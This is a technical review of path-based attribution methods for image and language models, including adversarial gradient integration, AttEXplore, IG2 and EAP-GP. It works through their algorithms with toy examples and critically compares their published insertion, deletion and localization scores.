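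The advantage disappears on text, where neighbouring numbers in the input don't form shapes. Kim and colleagues ran four tests with language models that classify reviews. At the usual overlap of 0.4, Blur IG scored below IG in all four tests, and Spectral IG did so in three.

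## Adversarial gradient integration

Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) uses the network's gradients to find both a baseline and a path, whereas black and blurred baselines are chosen without reference to the network. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) question whether a black image represents the absence of signal any better than white noise does. They replace the black image with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the network predicts a different class. AGI starts at the photograph and raises the score of a wrong class until the prediction changes. It adds up the true class's gradients along the way, repeats this for a sample of wrong classes and sums the results.

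### The two algorithms

Let $f^t$ be the network's output for the true class and $f^i$ its output for a wrong class $i$. The first algorithm produces an attribution map for one wrong class:

1. Stop if the network predicts class $i$, or after $m$ steps.
2. Compute the gradients of $f^i$ and $f^t$ at the current image.
3. Choose a step for each pixel $j$: $d_j = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial f^i/\partial x_j)$.
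4. Add $-d_j\,\partial f^t/\partial x_j$ to the pixel's running total.
5. Add the steps to the image and return to 1.

The minus sign is needed because the algorithm moves from the photograph to the adversarial example, while attributions measure the change from baseline to input. A pixel's attribution increases when changing that pixel during a step lowers the true class's output.

The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Pan and colleagues borrowed this step from a standard attack on classifiers because ordinary gradient ascent can stall at a local maximum before the prediction flips. The step limit ends the search if it still stalls.

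The adversarial gradient integration paper uses a step size of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and, in its timing example, at most 20 steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step changes a pixel by about 13 of the 256 brightness levels, and a pixel that always moves in the same direction crosses the whole range in 20 steps. The paper defines a targeted adversarial example as the closest altered image that the model assigns to the target class, but the algorithm doesn't search for the closest one or limit the total change.

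The second algorithm draws $k$ wrong classes at random, runs the first algorithm for each and adds up the maps. For each ImageNet photograph, Pan and colleagues sampled 20 of the 999 wrong classes. They argue that a sample is enough because the comparisons overlap. For example, the features that separate a Labrador from a cat also separate a shepherd dog from a cat. With 20 classes, 20 steps and two gradients per step, one photograph can require 800 gradients. That took about 15 seconds on their graphics card, and they estimate that running the classes in parallel would take less than a second.

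### Why a koala rather than a polecat

With a black baseline, IG explains why the koala score is higher for the photograph than for an empty image, whereas AGI with a single wrong class explains why the network predicts "koala" rather than that class. In the paper's example, the map for koala against toilet tissue highlights only the animal, while the map for koala against polecat also highlights part of the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk helps because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. This is plausible, but they didn't remove the trunk to see whether the polecat score would rise.

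A model with two features, the animal's body $b$ and the trunk $r$, reproduces the pattern. Both equal 1 in the photograph, and the three class scores are

$$\text{koala}=3b+r,\qquad \text{tissue}=5-4b,\qquad \text{polecat}=6-2.5b-2.5r .$$

The koala score starts at 4 and the other scores at 1. When AGI increases the tissue score, only $b$ changes, because that score depends only on the body. After nine steps $b$ has fallen to 0.55, and the tissue score (2.8) passes the koala score (2.65). The body receives an attribution of 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 and the trunk receives 0. When AGI increases the polecat score instead, both features fall together and the prediction changes after seven steps. The body then receives 1.05 and the trunk 0.35. Adding the two attribution maps gives (2.40, 0.35).

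Pan and colleagues justify the sum over classes by noting that softmax probabilities always add up to 1. Their gradients therefore add up to zero, which means that

$$\nabla f^t(x) = -\sum_{i\ne t}\nabla f^i(x).$$

From this they infer that explaining how the network separates the true class from all the others amounts to explaining the classification. The equation holds at every image, provided all the gradients are taken at that image. After the first step, however, the path toward each wrong class reaches a different image.

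The paper therefore only assumes that the summed AGI maps correspond to IG, and writes the relation as $\sum_i \mathrm{AGI}_i \sim -\mathrm{IG}$. The minus sign conflicts with the paper's definition, in which AGI and IG both integrate towards the photograph and usually have positive totals. Pan (2022) repeats the relation unchanged in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*.

AGI specifies only the wrong class, and its path ends at whatever image the ascent reaches. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) instead directs the path towards the hidden features of a chosen reference image.

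### Equal steps for every pixel

The signed step has a large effect on the attributions. Without polecat, the koala model has only two classes, koala and tissue. If the tissue score is $5-4b-0.001r$, the trunk's derivative is 4,000 times smaller than the body's, but both are negative, so the trunk and body each fall by 0.05 per step. The prediction flips after eight steps, with attributions of 1.2 for the body and 0.4 for the trunk. This is the same 3 to 1 ratio as in the comparison with polecat, although the trunk barely affects the tissue score.

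The paper's formal definition uses the gradient itself and would barely change the trunk's pixels. In a real network, nearly every pixel has some small effect on every class. A pixel irrelevant to the wrong class can then get a low score only if the true class's derivative is small or if the pixel's contributions at different steps cancel.

On each step, a pixel's contribution has magnitude $\varepsilon\,|\partial f^t/\partial x_j|$. The wrong class determines only the contribution's sign and the next image. With two classes, the softmax gradients are exact opposites, so every contribution is positive and the first step gives $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of the plain gradient. AGI is thus much closer to averaging plain gradients over nearby images than its description as a path integral suggests.

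Unlike IG, AGI can give credit to black pixels, because it moves dark and bright pixels equally far. In the paper's picture of an Indian elephant, IG misses the animal's shadowed body, while AGI highlights it.

A positive score also means something different in AGI. In the additive model $5x_1-5x_2$, an attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second, and AGI gives both a positive score. Each score measures how much the class output falls when the attack changes that pixel, which is closer to sensitivity than to the contribution of the pixel's brightness.

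Starting at the photograph can also bring back the saturation problem. In the one-feature ReLU example, the output is flat at $x=2$. If the wrong class's score is 1 minus this output, its gradient there is also zero, so AGI does not move and gives $x$ no credit. In a trained network, though, the gradient is rarely exactly zero, and the signed step moves every pixel by 0.05 however small the gradient is.

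### The argument from feature space

Pan and colleagues accept that an explanation should follow the shortest path, since a detour might bring in information about other images. Their main argument for the curved path is that the path should be shortest in the space of features the network has learned, which are the values of its last hidden layer, rather than in the space of pixels.

The output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the hidden features, so the score's gradient with respect to those features is constant and steepest ascent in feature space follows a straight line. According to the paper, backpropagating this gradient to the pixels yields the corresponding curve in pixel space.

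That last step doesn't follow. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden features, $w$ the weights of the wrong class and $J$ the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each hidden feature with respect to each pixel. The class score is $w^\top h(x)$, and its pixel gradient is $J^\top w$. A small step $\eta J^\top w$ in pixel space changes the hidden features by approximately

$$\Delta h = J(\eta J^\top w)=\eta\,JJ^\top w .$$

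A straight path in feature space would need $\Delta h$ to be parallel to $w$. That happens only if $w$ is an eigenvector of $JJ^\top$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Suppose there are two pixels and two hidden features, with

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pixel gradient is (2, 1), and a step along it moves the features in the direction (4, 1), about 31 degrees away from $w$. The first feature moves further because it responds more strongly to its pixel. Moving the features along (1, 1) would require moving the pixels along (0.5, 1). In a deep network, $J$ also changes from image to image, so a path that starts in the right direction will generally bend away from it.

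The algorithm departs further from the argument by taking the sign of the gradient, which changes the features by $\varepsilon J\,\mathrm{sign}(J^\top w)$. The method's two arguments also require different outputs. The feature-space argument requires logits, because only they are linear in the hidden features, but the argument for summing over classes requires softmax probabilities, because only their gradients sum to zero. The gradient of a class probability with respect to the features generally changes direction as the probabilities change. Pan and colleagues say that linearity is unnecessary because steepest ascent works without it. The algorithm still runs without linearity, but its path in feature space is no longer guaranteed to be straight.

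The path might still give good attributions for some other reason. To test this, Pan and colleagues kept the adversarial endpoints and replaced the curved path with a straight line in pixel space. This is the right way to separate the path's effect from the baseline's, but they judged the results only by eye. The straight-line maps looked sparser, with high values scattered instead of concentrated on the object.

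Part of the difference may come from pixels that change along the path but return to their starting values. The curved path can give these pixels large scores that depend more on the path than on the model, as in the detour through $x_1x_2$, so a denser map isn't necessarily more faithful.

### A separate total for each wrong class

For one wrong class, completeness requires the attributions to sum to the true class's output at the photograph minus its output at that class's endpoint $x'_i$. Summed over a sample $S$ of $k$ classes, the total is

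$$\sum_j \mathrm{AGI}_j = k\,f^t(x)-\sum_{i\in S}f^t(x'_i).$$

Suppose the koala probability is 0.95 at the photograph and 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 at three endpoints. The attributions sum to 0.55 + 0.80 + 0.90 = 2.25. Dividing by three gives 0.75, the average fall in the koala probability. The final map therefore reflects an average over several comparisons, and a class contributes more to the total when the koala probability at its endpoint is lower. A different random sample would change both the total and the map.

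In AGI, one procedure chooses both the baseline and the path, because the baseline is the point where the ascent stops. If the wrong class overtakes the koala class when the koala probability is still 0.40, the attributions don't account for that remaining 0.40. If the search runs out of steps, completeness holds relative to an image that the network may still classify as a koala.

All of this is exact only for infinitely small steps, and AGI takes large ones. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an AGI step that moves all 150,528 values by 0.05 has a Euclidean length of 19.4. The straight line from black to a photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 is 194 long, so each of 200 IG steps covers about 1. An AGI step is about 20 times as long, and the gradient at its start may poorly approximate the gradient over the rest of the step. Pan and colleagues infer completeness from AGI's definition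 as a path integral, but this doesn't establish that the computed scores come close to satisfying completeness.

### The 1,000-image test

Pan and colleagues measured deletion and insertion scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table, the number after "AGI" is the number of wrong classes sampled.

| Method | Inception-v3, deletion | Inception-v3, insertion | ResNet-152, deletion | ResNet-152, insertion |
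|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.032 | 0.294 | 0.030 | 0.262 |
| Plain gradient | 0.036 | 0.537 | 0.056 | 0.407 |
| AGI-1 | 0.043 | 0.408 | 0.044 | 0.405 |
| AGI-5 | 0.043 | 0.503 | 0.052 | 0.475 |
| AGI-10 | 0.046 | 0.532 | 0.056 | 0.489 |
| AGI-20 | 0.048 | 0.561 | 0.060 | 0.503 |

On Inception-v3, AGI with 20 classes nearly doubles IG's insertion score, but the plain gradient, which uses no path or baseline, achieves 91% of that gain. AGI scores below the plain gradient with one, five or ten classes, and only 0.024 above it with 20. AGI's advantage over the plain gradient is larger on ResNet-152, where five classes are enough for a clear lead and 20 classes give a lead of 0.096.

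Pan and colleagues conclude that the scores level off as AGI samples more classes. On Inception-v3, each extra class adds about 0.014 to the score up to ten classes and about 0.003 after that. The last ten classes still matter because they raise AGI's score above the plain gradient's. Some of the gain from adding classes may come from averaging out noise rather than from new comparisons.

Deletion scores worsen at the same time, rising from 0.032 for IG to 0.048 for AGI-20 on Inception-v3 and from 0.030 to 0.060 on ResNet-152. Pan and colleagues reply that all these scores are sufficiently small, and that very small deletion scores are less informative because removing a few pixels can itself act as an adversarial attack. This is a reason to give the difference less weight, but not to count it in AGI's favour. AGI's deletion score also worsens or stays level each time the number of classes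 increases, on both networks.

The paper's heat maps also call for some caution, because Pan and colleagues clipped the scores before displaying them. For every method, they raised scores below the 80th percentile to that level and capped those above the 99th, which hides any differences among the lowest 80% of scores. AGI passed two visual checks on an example image: its map changed substantially when they randomized the network's weights, and also when they randomized the data labels.

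### AttEXplore and later versions

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *AttEXplore* that a path towards one chosen class may first cross into several others. For instance, the network might predict polecat partway along a path from koala to toilet tissue. AttEXplore drops the target class and raises the loss for the true class, so the path can lead to any wrong class.

At each step it makes 20 altered copies of the current image by adding noise to the pixels and randomly rescaling the image's frequency components. It averages the loss gradients over the copies, giving an average $\bar g$, and moves every pixel by $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g_j)$. The pixel's score grows by

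$$\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g_j)\,\bar g_j=\eta\,|\bar g_j| .$$

AttEXplore's scores are sums of absolute averaged gradients, so they can never be negative, and the method is similar to SmoothGrad applied at a series of nearby images. The series matters little, since raising the number of steps from 5 to 30 increased the insertion score on Inception-v3 only from 0.4615 to 0.4663.

The random changes come from transferable attacks, which produce adversarial examples that also fool networks other than the one attacked. Zhu and colleagues argue that such attacks find more general decision boundaries, and that altering an input is similar to altering the network's weights. Their example is a weighted sum with weights (1, 2) and inputs (3, 4), where setting either the first weight or the first input to zero lowers the output from 11 to 8. This equivalence doesn't generally hold for a deep network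 with many layers of weights. Transferability is also a questionable goal for an attribution method, because it favours features that many networks share, while attributions should describe one particular network, including its quirks.

AttEXplore++, a version from December 2024, replaces the attack. In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried nine attacks on each of five networks, and the final scores match the best insertion result for each network almost exactly. Insertion improved and deletion worsened on all five networks. On Inception-v3, insertion rose from 0.461 to 0.534 and deletion rose from 0.029 to 0.050. On the vision transformer MaxViT-T, ordinary SmoothGrad beat AttEXplore++ on both measures, with 0.643 against 0.637 for insertion and 0.112 against 0.175 for deletion.

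In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) weight the noise in low and high frequencies separately. They report an insertion score of 0.480 on Inception-v3, against 0.424 for AttEXplore, but they scored 11 weightings for every image and kept the best. The best single weighting for all images scores 0.422, slightly below AttEXplore. No single weighting beats AttEXplore on ResNet-50 or VGG-16 either. A single weighting helps only on MaxViT-T, where it raises insertion from 0.465 to 0.521.

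These papers also retested the older methods. The table compares their insertion scores on Inception-v3.

| Source | IG | Plain gradient | AGI | AttEXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0.294 | 0.537 | 0.561 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, AttEXplore | 0.227 | 0.397 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Zhu and colleagues, AttEXplore++ | 0.227 | 0.198 | 0.423 | 0.461 |
| Yavari and colleagues | 0.168 | – | 0.414 | 0.424 |

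AGI beats IG by a wide margin in all four papers. Its lead over the plain gradient is much less certain, ranging from 0.024 to 0.225, mostly because the plain gradient's score varies. That score may vary because some evaluations rank pixels by the signed gradient and others by its absolute value. AttEXplore's advantage over AGI is also unstable. In Yavari and colleagues' retest, AGI had better insertion and deletion scores on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the reverse of the original AttEXplore paper's finding.

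## Paths toward a counterfactual example: IG2

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) aim for a real input from a wrong class, which they call the reference, whereas AGI aims only for the class. For example, to explain why a network classifies a photograph as a Doberman, a user might choose a photograph of a gorilla as the reference. IG2 then alters the Doberman photograph step by step until the network's hidden features for it resemble those for the gorilla. The final altered image, rather than the gorilla photograph, is the baseline, and the images leading to it form the path, called GradPath. Zhuo and Ge call the baseline GradCF, where CF stands for counterfactual, meaning an input changed so that the model gives a different answer.

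### Two gradients multiplied

Let $h(z)$ be the values in the network's second-to-last layer for an image $z$, and let $r$ be the reference. The search reduces the squared distance $D(z)=\lVert h(z)-h(r)\rVert^2$. It starts at the photograph, $z_0=x$, and repeats the update

$$z_{s+1}=z_s-\eta\,\frac{\nabla D(z_s)}{\lVert\nabla D(z_s)\rVert}.$$

Every step has Euclidean length $\eta$, and each pixel changes in proportion to the derivative of the distance with respect to that pixel. Unlike in AGI, pixels with little effect on the distance therefore stay almost the same.

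As in AGI, the attributions run back from the baseline to the photograph, which gives

$$A_i=\sum_s\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(z_s)\;\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}(z_s)\;\frac{\eta}{\lVert\nabla D(z_s)\rVert}.$$

The name IG2 refers to this product of two gradients. A pixel gets credit when brightening it would both raise the class score and move the image further from the reference. If brightening it affects only the class score, the pixel gets no credit. Zhuo and Ge argue that the second gradient filters out noise in the first.

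The filter can only remove noise that the two gradients don't share, and both pass back through the same layers. In the extreme case where $h$ is the output, the gradients are parallel and each score is proportional to a squared derivative, as in IDGI, so errors add up instead of cancelling. The ripple example, $F=x_3+0.01\sin(500(x_1-x_2))$, shows this with a black reference. Very small steps descend into the nearest trough of the ripple and then lower $x_3$, so the two irrelevant pixels score only about 0.005 each. Larger steps jump back and forth across the trough, and every jump adds a positive amount to both pixels' scores.

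On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge use 500 fairly large steps, with $\eta=1024$ and pixel values from 0 to 255, so each step moves a typical value by about two brightness levels. The path's total length is 512,000, nearly eight times that of a straight line from black to a typical photograph. Zhuo and Ge report that the attributions hardly change once the distance has stopped falling. Step size matters more, since small steps give cleaner maps that miss parts of the object and large steps give fuller but noisier ones.

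IG2 also needs about ten references per photograph and averages the resulting attributions. It takes 108 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 8 for IG and 37 for Guided IG.

### The maximum of two features

Zhuo and Ge illustrate the method with $y=\max(x_1,\,x_2-1)$, using the input (3, 3) and the reference (0, 0). The output at the input is 3. On the straight line from the reference to the input, $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2-1$, so IG attributes 3 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Zhuo and Ge find the zero for $x_2$ unintuitive. A good argument for their view is that if $x_1$ drops to 0, the output falls only to 2, because $x_2-1$ is then the larger term. The Shapley-Shubik method gives (2, 1).

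The IG2 search first lowers $x_1$ from 3 to 2. The two terms are now equal, so the output can fall further only if both features fall. Both then fall until the search reaches (0, 1), where the output is 0, as it is at the reference. The first leg gives $x_1$ a credit of 1, and the two features share the remaining 2. Zhuo and Ge attribute IG2's results to the new baseline as well as the path, but the baseline doesn't affect the result here, because a straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3) still gives (3, 0).

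The features have no defined split of the remaining 2, because that leg runs along the crease of the maximum. In practice the search zigzags across the crease, lowering $x_1$ and $x_2$ in turn. The product formula gives full credit for every step, although the output falls by only one step's length for every two steps. The resulting attributions are (3, 2), which total 5 when the output changes by only 3, and smaller steps don't reduce the excess. Zhuo and Ge prove completeness by noting that IG2 is a path method. That argument holds for the exact integral on a path that crosses creases, but a downhill search on a ReLU network can also get drawn into running along them.

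### What kind of baseline the search finds

Zhuo and Ge want a baseline that the network assigns to another class, that is close to real data, and that relates to the input. A black image meets none of these criteria. GradCF relates to the input because the search starts there, and it will usually change class once its features match the reference's. But the search doesn't constrain it to be realistic. Zhuo and Ge describe the procedure as the optimization behind adversarial attacks, without the usual limit on the size of the change. Very different images can produce similar hidden features, so a Doberman image altered to match a gorilla's hidden features need not look like a gorilla, or like any photograph.

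The best evidence for IG2's baseline comes from handwritten digits. Given a 5 and references of 3, 6 and 9, IG2 highlighted the gaps that a pen stroke would have to close to turn the 5 into each of those digits. Filling in the gaps made the network predict the reference's digit. Straight-line paths from real digits instead emphasized the upper right of the 5, and erasing those pixels left the prediction unchanged. These edits test what the network responds to rather than how the map looks, but they cover only one 5.

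The reference also affects how IG2 scores interchangeable features. Zhuo and Ge show that two such features with equal input values get equal scores, even if their values differ in the reference. But their proof requires the hidden features, as well as the output, to depend on the two inputs in the same way. Suppose the output is $x_1+x_2$ and the hidden features are $x_1$ and $x_2$. With input (1, 1) and reference (0, 1), the search lowers only $x_1$, and the scores are (1, 0). These scores sensibly describe how the input differs from this reference, but another reference would give (0, 1). Kim and colleagues similarly note that when an image is rotated or mirrored, an AGI or IG2 map isn't guaranteed to rotate or flip with it, even if the classifier's output stays the same.

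### A test with known answers

Zhuo and Ge ran one comparison on XAI-BENCH, a benchmark that uses artificial data so that the true contributions can be calculated. They drew five independent features from a normal distribution. Three of them determine a yes-or-no label through functions that jump between fixed levels, and the other two have no effect on it. They trained a small three-layer network to predict the label.

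The comparison included IG, Guided IG and Expected IG, which averages straight-line attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. It also included two methods that approximate Shapley values: KernelSHAP, which uses sampling, and DeepSHAP, which uses a faster rule for neural networks. Faithfulness here is the correlation between the scores and estimates of each feature's marginal contribution. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict changes in output when features are replaced, so lower is better.

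| Method | Faithfulness | Correlation with true Shapley values | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.033 | −0.060 | 0.034 |
| IG | 0.349 | 0.714 | 0.015 |
| Guided IG | 0.342 | 0.681 | 0.021 |
| Expected IG | 0.596 | 0.814 | 0.014 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.380 | 0.821 | 0.014 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.370 | 0.901 | 0.015 |
| IG2 | 0.610 | 0.833 | 0.021 |

Guided IG, which changes only the path, does slightly worse than IG on all three measures. Expected IG keeps the straight path and changes only the baselines, yet it achieves about 95% of IG2's gain in faithfulness and 84% of its gain in agreement with the Shapley values. IG2 leads Expected IG by 0.014 in faithfulness and 0.019 in agreement with the Shapley values, both reported without margins of error. IG2's infidelity is worse than IG's.

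Zero is an unusually poor baseline for these data because the third feature's contribution to the label, $\lfloor 2\cos(\pi x_3)\rfloor$, peaks at $x_3=0$. When $x_3=0.2$, the feature contributes more to the label than it does for most inputs, but its attribution is small because 0.2 is close to the baseline. Changing the path can do little to correct this, but drawing baselines from the data can help substantially.

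The benchmark's monotonicity measure checks whether higher-scored features have larger marginal effects. It is hard to trust here because random scores reach 0.458, above IG's 0.440 and KernelSHAP's 0.435.

### Photographs, wafers, questions and faces

Zhuo and Ge then tested the methods on four real tasks. An Inception-v3 network classified ImageNet photographs. A smaller network sorted maps of defects on silicon wafers into eight failure patterns and a normal class, with normal wafers as references. A third network labelled faces from the CelebA collection with attributes such as black hair or earrings, and a fourth sorted questions by the type of answer they call for. The table gives localization and insertion scores for the three image tasks. Zhuo and Ge call the second measure a softmax information curve, but their description is closer to insertion.

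| Method | ImageNet, localization | ImageNet, insertion | Wafers, localization | Wafers, insertion | Faces, localization | Faces, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.482 | 0.467 | 0.570 | 0.661 | 0.748 | 0.745 |
| IG | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.705 | 0.740 |
| Guided IG | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.653 | 0.744 |
| Expected IG | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
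| DeepSHAP | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0.863 | 0.890 | 0.699 | 0.750 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.747 | 0.561 | 0.683 | 0.707 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| IG2 | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.795 | 0.815 |

IG2 clearly leads on ImageNet insertion, where it beats Expected IG by 0.099 even though both use the same kinds of counterfactual images. Their ImageNet deletion scores are nearly equal, at 0.115 and 0.116. On wafers, IG2 and Expected IG are close on every measure, and DeepSHAP beats both on localization and deletion.

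Guided IG scores worse than ordinary IG on several measures. Its insertion score is lower on wafers (0.789 against 0.829), its deletion score is worse on ImageNet (0.212 against 0.205), and on faces both its localization score and its deletion score (0.370 against 0.314) are worse. Both methods use a black baseline here, so neither can assign any attribution to the black pixels in a picture labelled "black hair". On faces, even the plain gradient localizes better than either method. The marked areas for the faces came from another neural network that divides a face into parts, so that network's errors also affect the localization scores.

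The path methods scored almost the same on the questions. Insertion was 0.937 for IG, 0.938 for Guided IG, 0.940 for Expected IG and 0.942 for IG2. Zhuo and Ge prefer IG2's word scores because they fit grammar better. In a question about the name of a Protestant revolt, IG gives high scores to "what" and "against", while IG2 gives a high score to "revolt". But a network may well rely on "what", even if that fits grammar less well.

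The user's choice of reference also affects the results. For ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge compared random references with references from the classes the network ranked highest. Those from the top-ranked classes raised localization from 0.864 to 0.905 when the picture contained a distracting second object, such as the player behind a saxophone, but lowered it from 0.781 to 0.755 when the object stood on a plain background. The published ImageNet scores use random references, so Zhuo and Ge didn't tune this choice to each picture.

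### How much the path contributes

Zhuo and Ge combined different paths and baselines on the wafer maps to separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline. "Share on pattern" is the share of total attribution that falls on the marked defect.

| Path | Baseline | Localization | Share on pattern | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.342 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
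| Straight line | Training data | 0.810 | 0.445 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.510 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.758 | 0.450 | 0.789 | 0.050 |
| Guided IG | GradCF | 0.781 | 0.472 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| GradPath | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.551 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

Replacing the black baseline with GradCF while keeping the straight line accounts for 97% of IG2's gain in localization and 80% of its gain in both the share on the pattern and deletion. For insertion, however, the new baseline adds only 0.013, and the curved path adds 0.056, about four fifths of the gain.

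Even that last figure looks less impressive beside the main wafer results. Expected IG, which runs straight lines from real wafers, scored 0.883 on insertion there, close to IG2's 0.898 and well above the 0.842 for the straight line from GradCF. It also scored well above the 0.777 for straight lines from training data in the ablation, probably because it drew its baselines only from normal wafers, while the ablation drew from the training data more broadly. Zhuo and Ge don't discuss this gap. If that explanation is right, choosing real baselines well recovers most of the improvement that seemed to come from the curved path.

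The ablation can't test GradPath from a black baseline, because the search creates its own endpoint. It also covers only one small network, on a task with an obvious reference class. Zhuo and Ge did not repeat it on ImageNet, where IG2's lead over Expected IG is largest and the path might matter more.

### A retest on six networks

An outside comparison on ImageNet gave very different results. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) tested IG2 and nine other methods on about 1,000 photographs while evaluating their own path method.

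| Network | Insertion: IG | Guided IG | IG2 | Deletion: IG | Guided IG | IG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.675 | 0.596 | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.289 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.448 | 0.369 | 0.178 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.481 | 0.527 | 0.424 | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.233 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.570 | 0.602 | 0.505 | 0.278 | 0.243 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.587 | 0.631 | 0.539 | 0.324 | 0.275 | 0.343 |
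| VGG-19 | 0.450 | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.170 | 0.148 | 0.159 |

IG2 has a lower insertion score than IG on all six networks, by more than the margins of error, and a better deletion score only on VGG-19. Guided IG scores better than IG on both measures on all six networks. AGI also has a lower insertion score than IG on every network here, although it beat IG easily in its own paper and three others. IG2 does, however, produce the most concentrated maps of any method on every network.

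IG2 does better on measures that take the size of the scores into account. Martino and Tschiatschek report a version of deletion that also measures whether the scores shrink in step with the network's confidence, and IG2 beats IG on it for every network. IG2 also has lower infidelity than IG, the reverse of the XAI-BENCH result. However, seven of the eleven methods have an infidelity between 0.020 and 0.022 on Inception-v3, as one would expect if their scores were too small to affect the calculation.

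The reversal on insertion may come from how the two tests handle pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek start from a locally blurred photograph and rank pixels by the absolute value of their attribution scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores go in early. They also measure confidence relative to the blurred and original images. Any of these choices, or different settings for IG2, could change the order of the methods. IG2's large lead on ImageNet in the original paper therefore doesn't carry over to other reasonable versions of the test.

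### The same kind of path in language models

Research on circuits, the small sets of connections inside a language model that carry out a particular behaviour, also uses a similar path. In one standard task, the model reads that Amy and Laura got a snack and that Laura decided to give it to someone, and it should continue with "Amy". Researchers compare this prompt with a corrupted one in which Nicholas does the giving, and look for the connections that account for the difference.

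An established method, EAP-IG, scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(a_u-a'_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_v}(z_j),$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the activations of $u$ on the original and corrupted prompts, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ measures the behaviour. The points $z_j$ lie on a straight line between the two sets of activations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that the gradients near both ends of this line were close to zero. They replaced it with a path also named GradPath, on which each step has length one and reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted prompt.

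EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the fixed difference $a_u-a'_u$ instead of the movement at each step, so it isn't strictly a path method and the argument for completeness doesn't apply. The number of steps also determines how far the path goes. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, and they suggest this is because the path starts to oscillate near the corrupted input.

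With only 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's connections kept, the circuit found by EAP-GP recovered 80.1% of the model's behaviour on the Amy and Laura task, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG. This was the widest gap on that task, but EAP-GP took nearly five times as long to run. With 1.9% of the connections, both methods recovered about 65%, and with 1%, EAP-IG was slightly ahead. Across six tasks and seven circuit sizes, EAP-GP did better in 34 of the 42 comparisons. On the much larger GPT-2 XL, its lead never exceeded 2.6 percentage points on the Amy and Laura task, but it reached 14 points on a task about naming the category a word belongs to. The paper's tables conflict on a task about comparing years. At the same circuit size, one table gives 99.8% for EAP-GP and 97.6% for EAP-IG, while another gives 99.0% and 99.5%.

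Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tried EAP-GP on two further-trained versions of GPT-2 Small and got much worse circuits than with EAP-IG. On the version with standard training, the area under the recovery curve for the Amy and Laura task was −0.97 for EAP-GP and 0.87 for EAP-IG. A negative area means many circuits did worse than the fully corrupted model. Elimadi wrote the code from the published description, used one shared path for all connections to save time, and warns that a bug could be responsible. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, include EAP-GP in their software library for circuit research but recommend EAP-IG as the default.

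## Paths kept close to real data

AGI and IG2 follow gradients, so their intermediate images need not look like photographs. Several other methods try to keep the whole path among realistic images. These methods are motivated by the fact that a network learns from its training images, few of which resemble a photograph at a tenth of its brightness or the half-finished images on a Guided IG path. The gradients at such images may have little to do with how the network responds to real pictures.

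### The off-manifold argument

According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. At each point on this surface, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay realistic, as when a dog turns its head.

Suppose that images have two pixels and the manifold of realistic images is the circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$. At (0.6, 0.8) the tangent direction is (0.8, −0.6), so a small realistic change that brightens the first pixel must darken the second. Guided IG can change one pixel alone, and raising the first by 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.8), which is 0.063 outside the circle. In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a small enough step leaves the manifold if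 its component perpendicular to the tangent space is larger than the manifold's curvature allows. The proof doesn't show that gradients get worse off the manifold. It also assumes that the step starts on the manifold, a condition that an all-black baseline is unlikely to meet.

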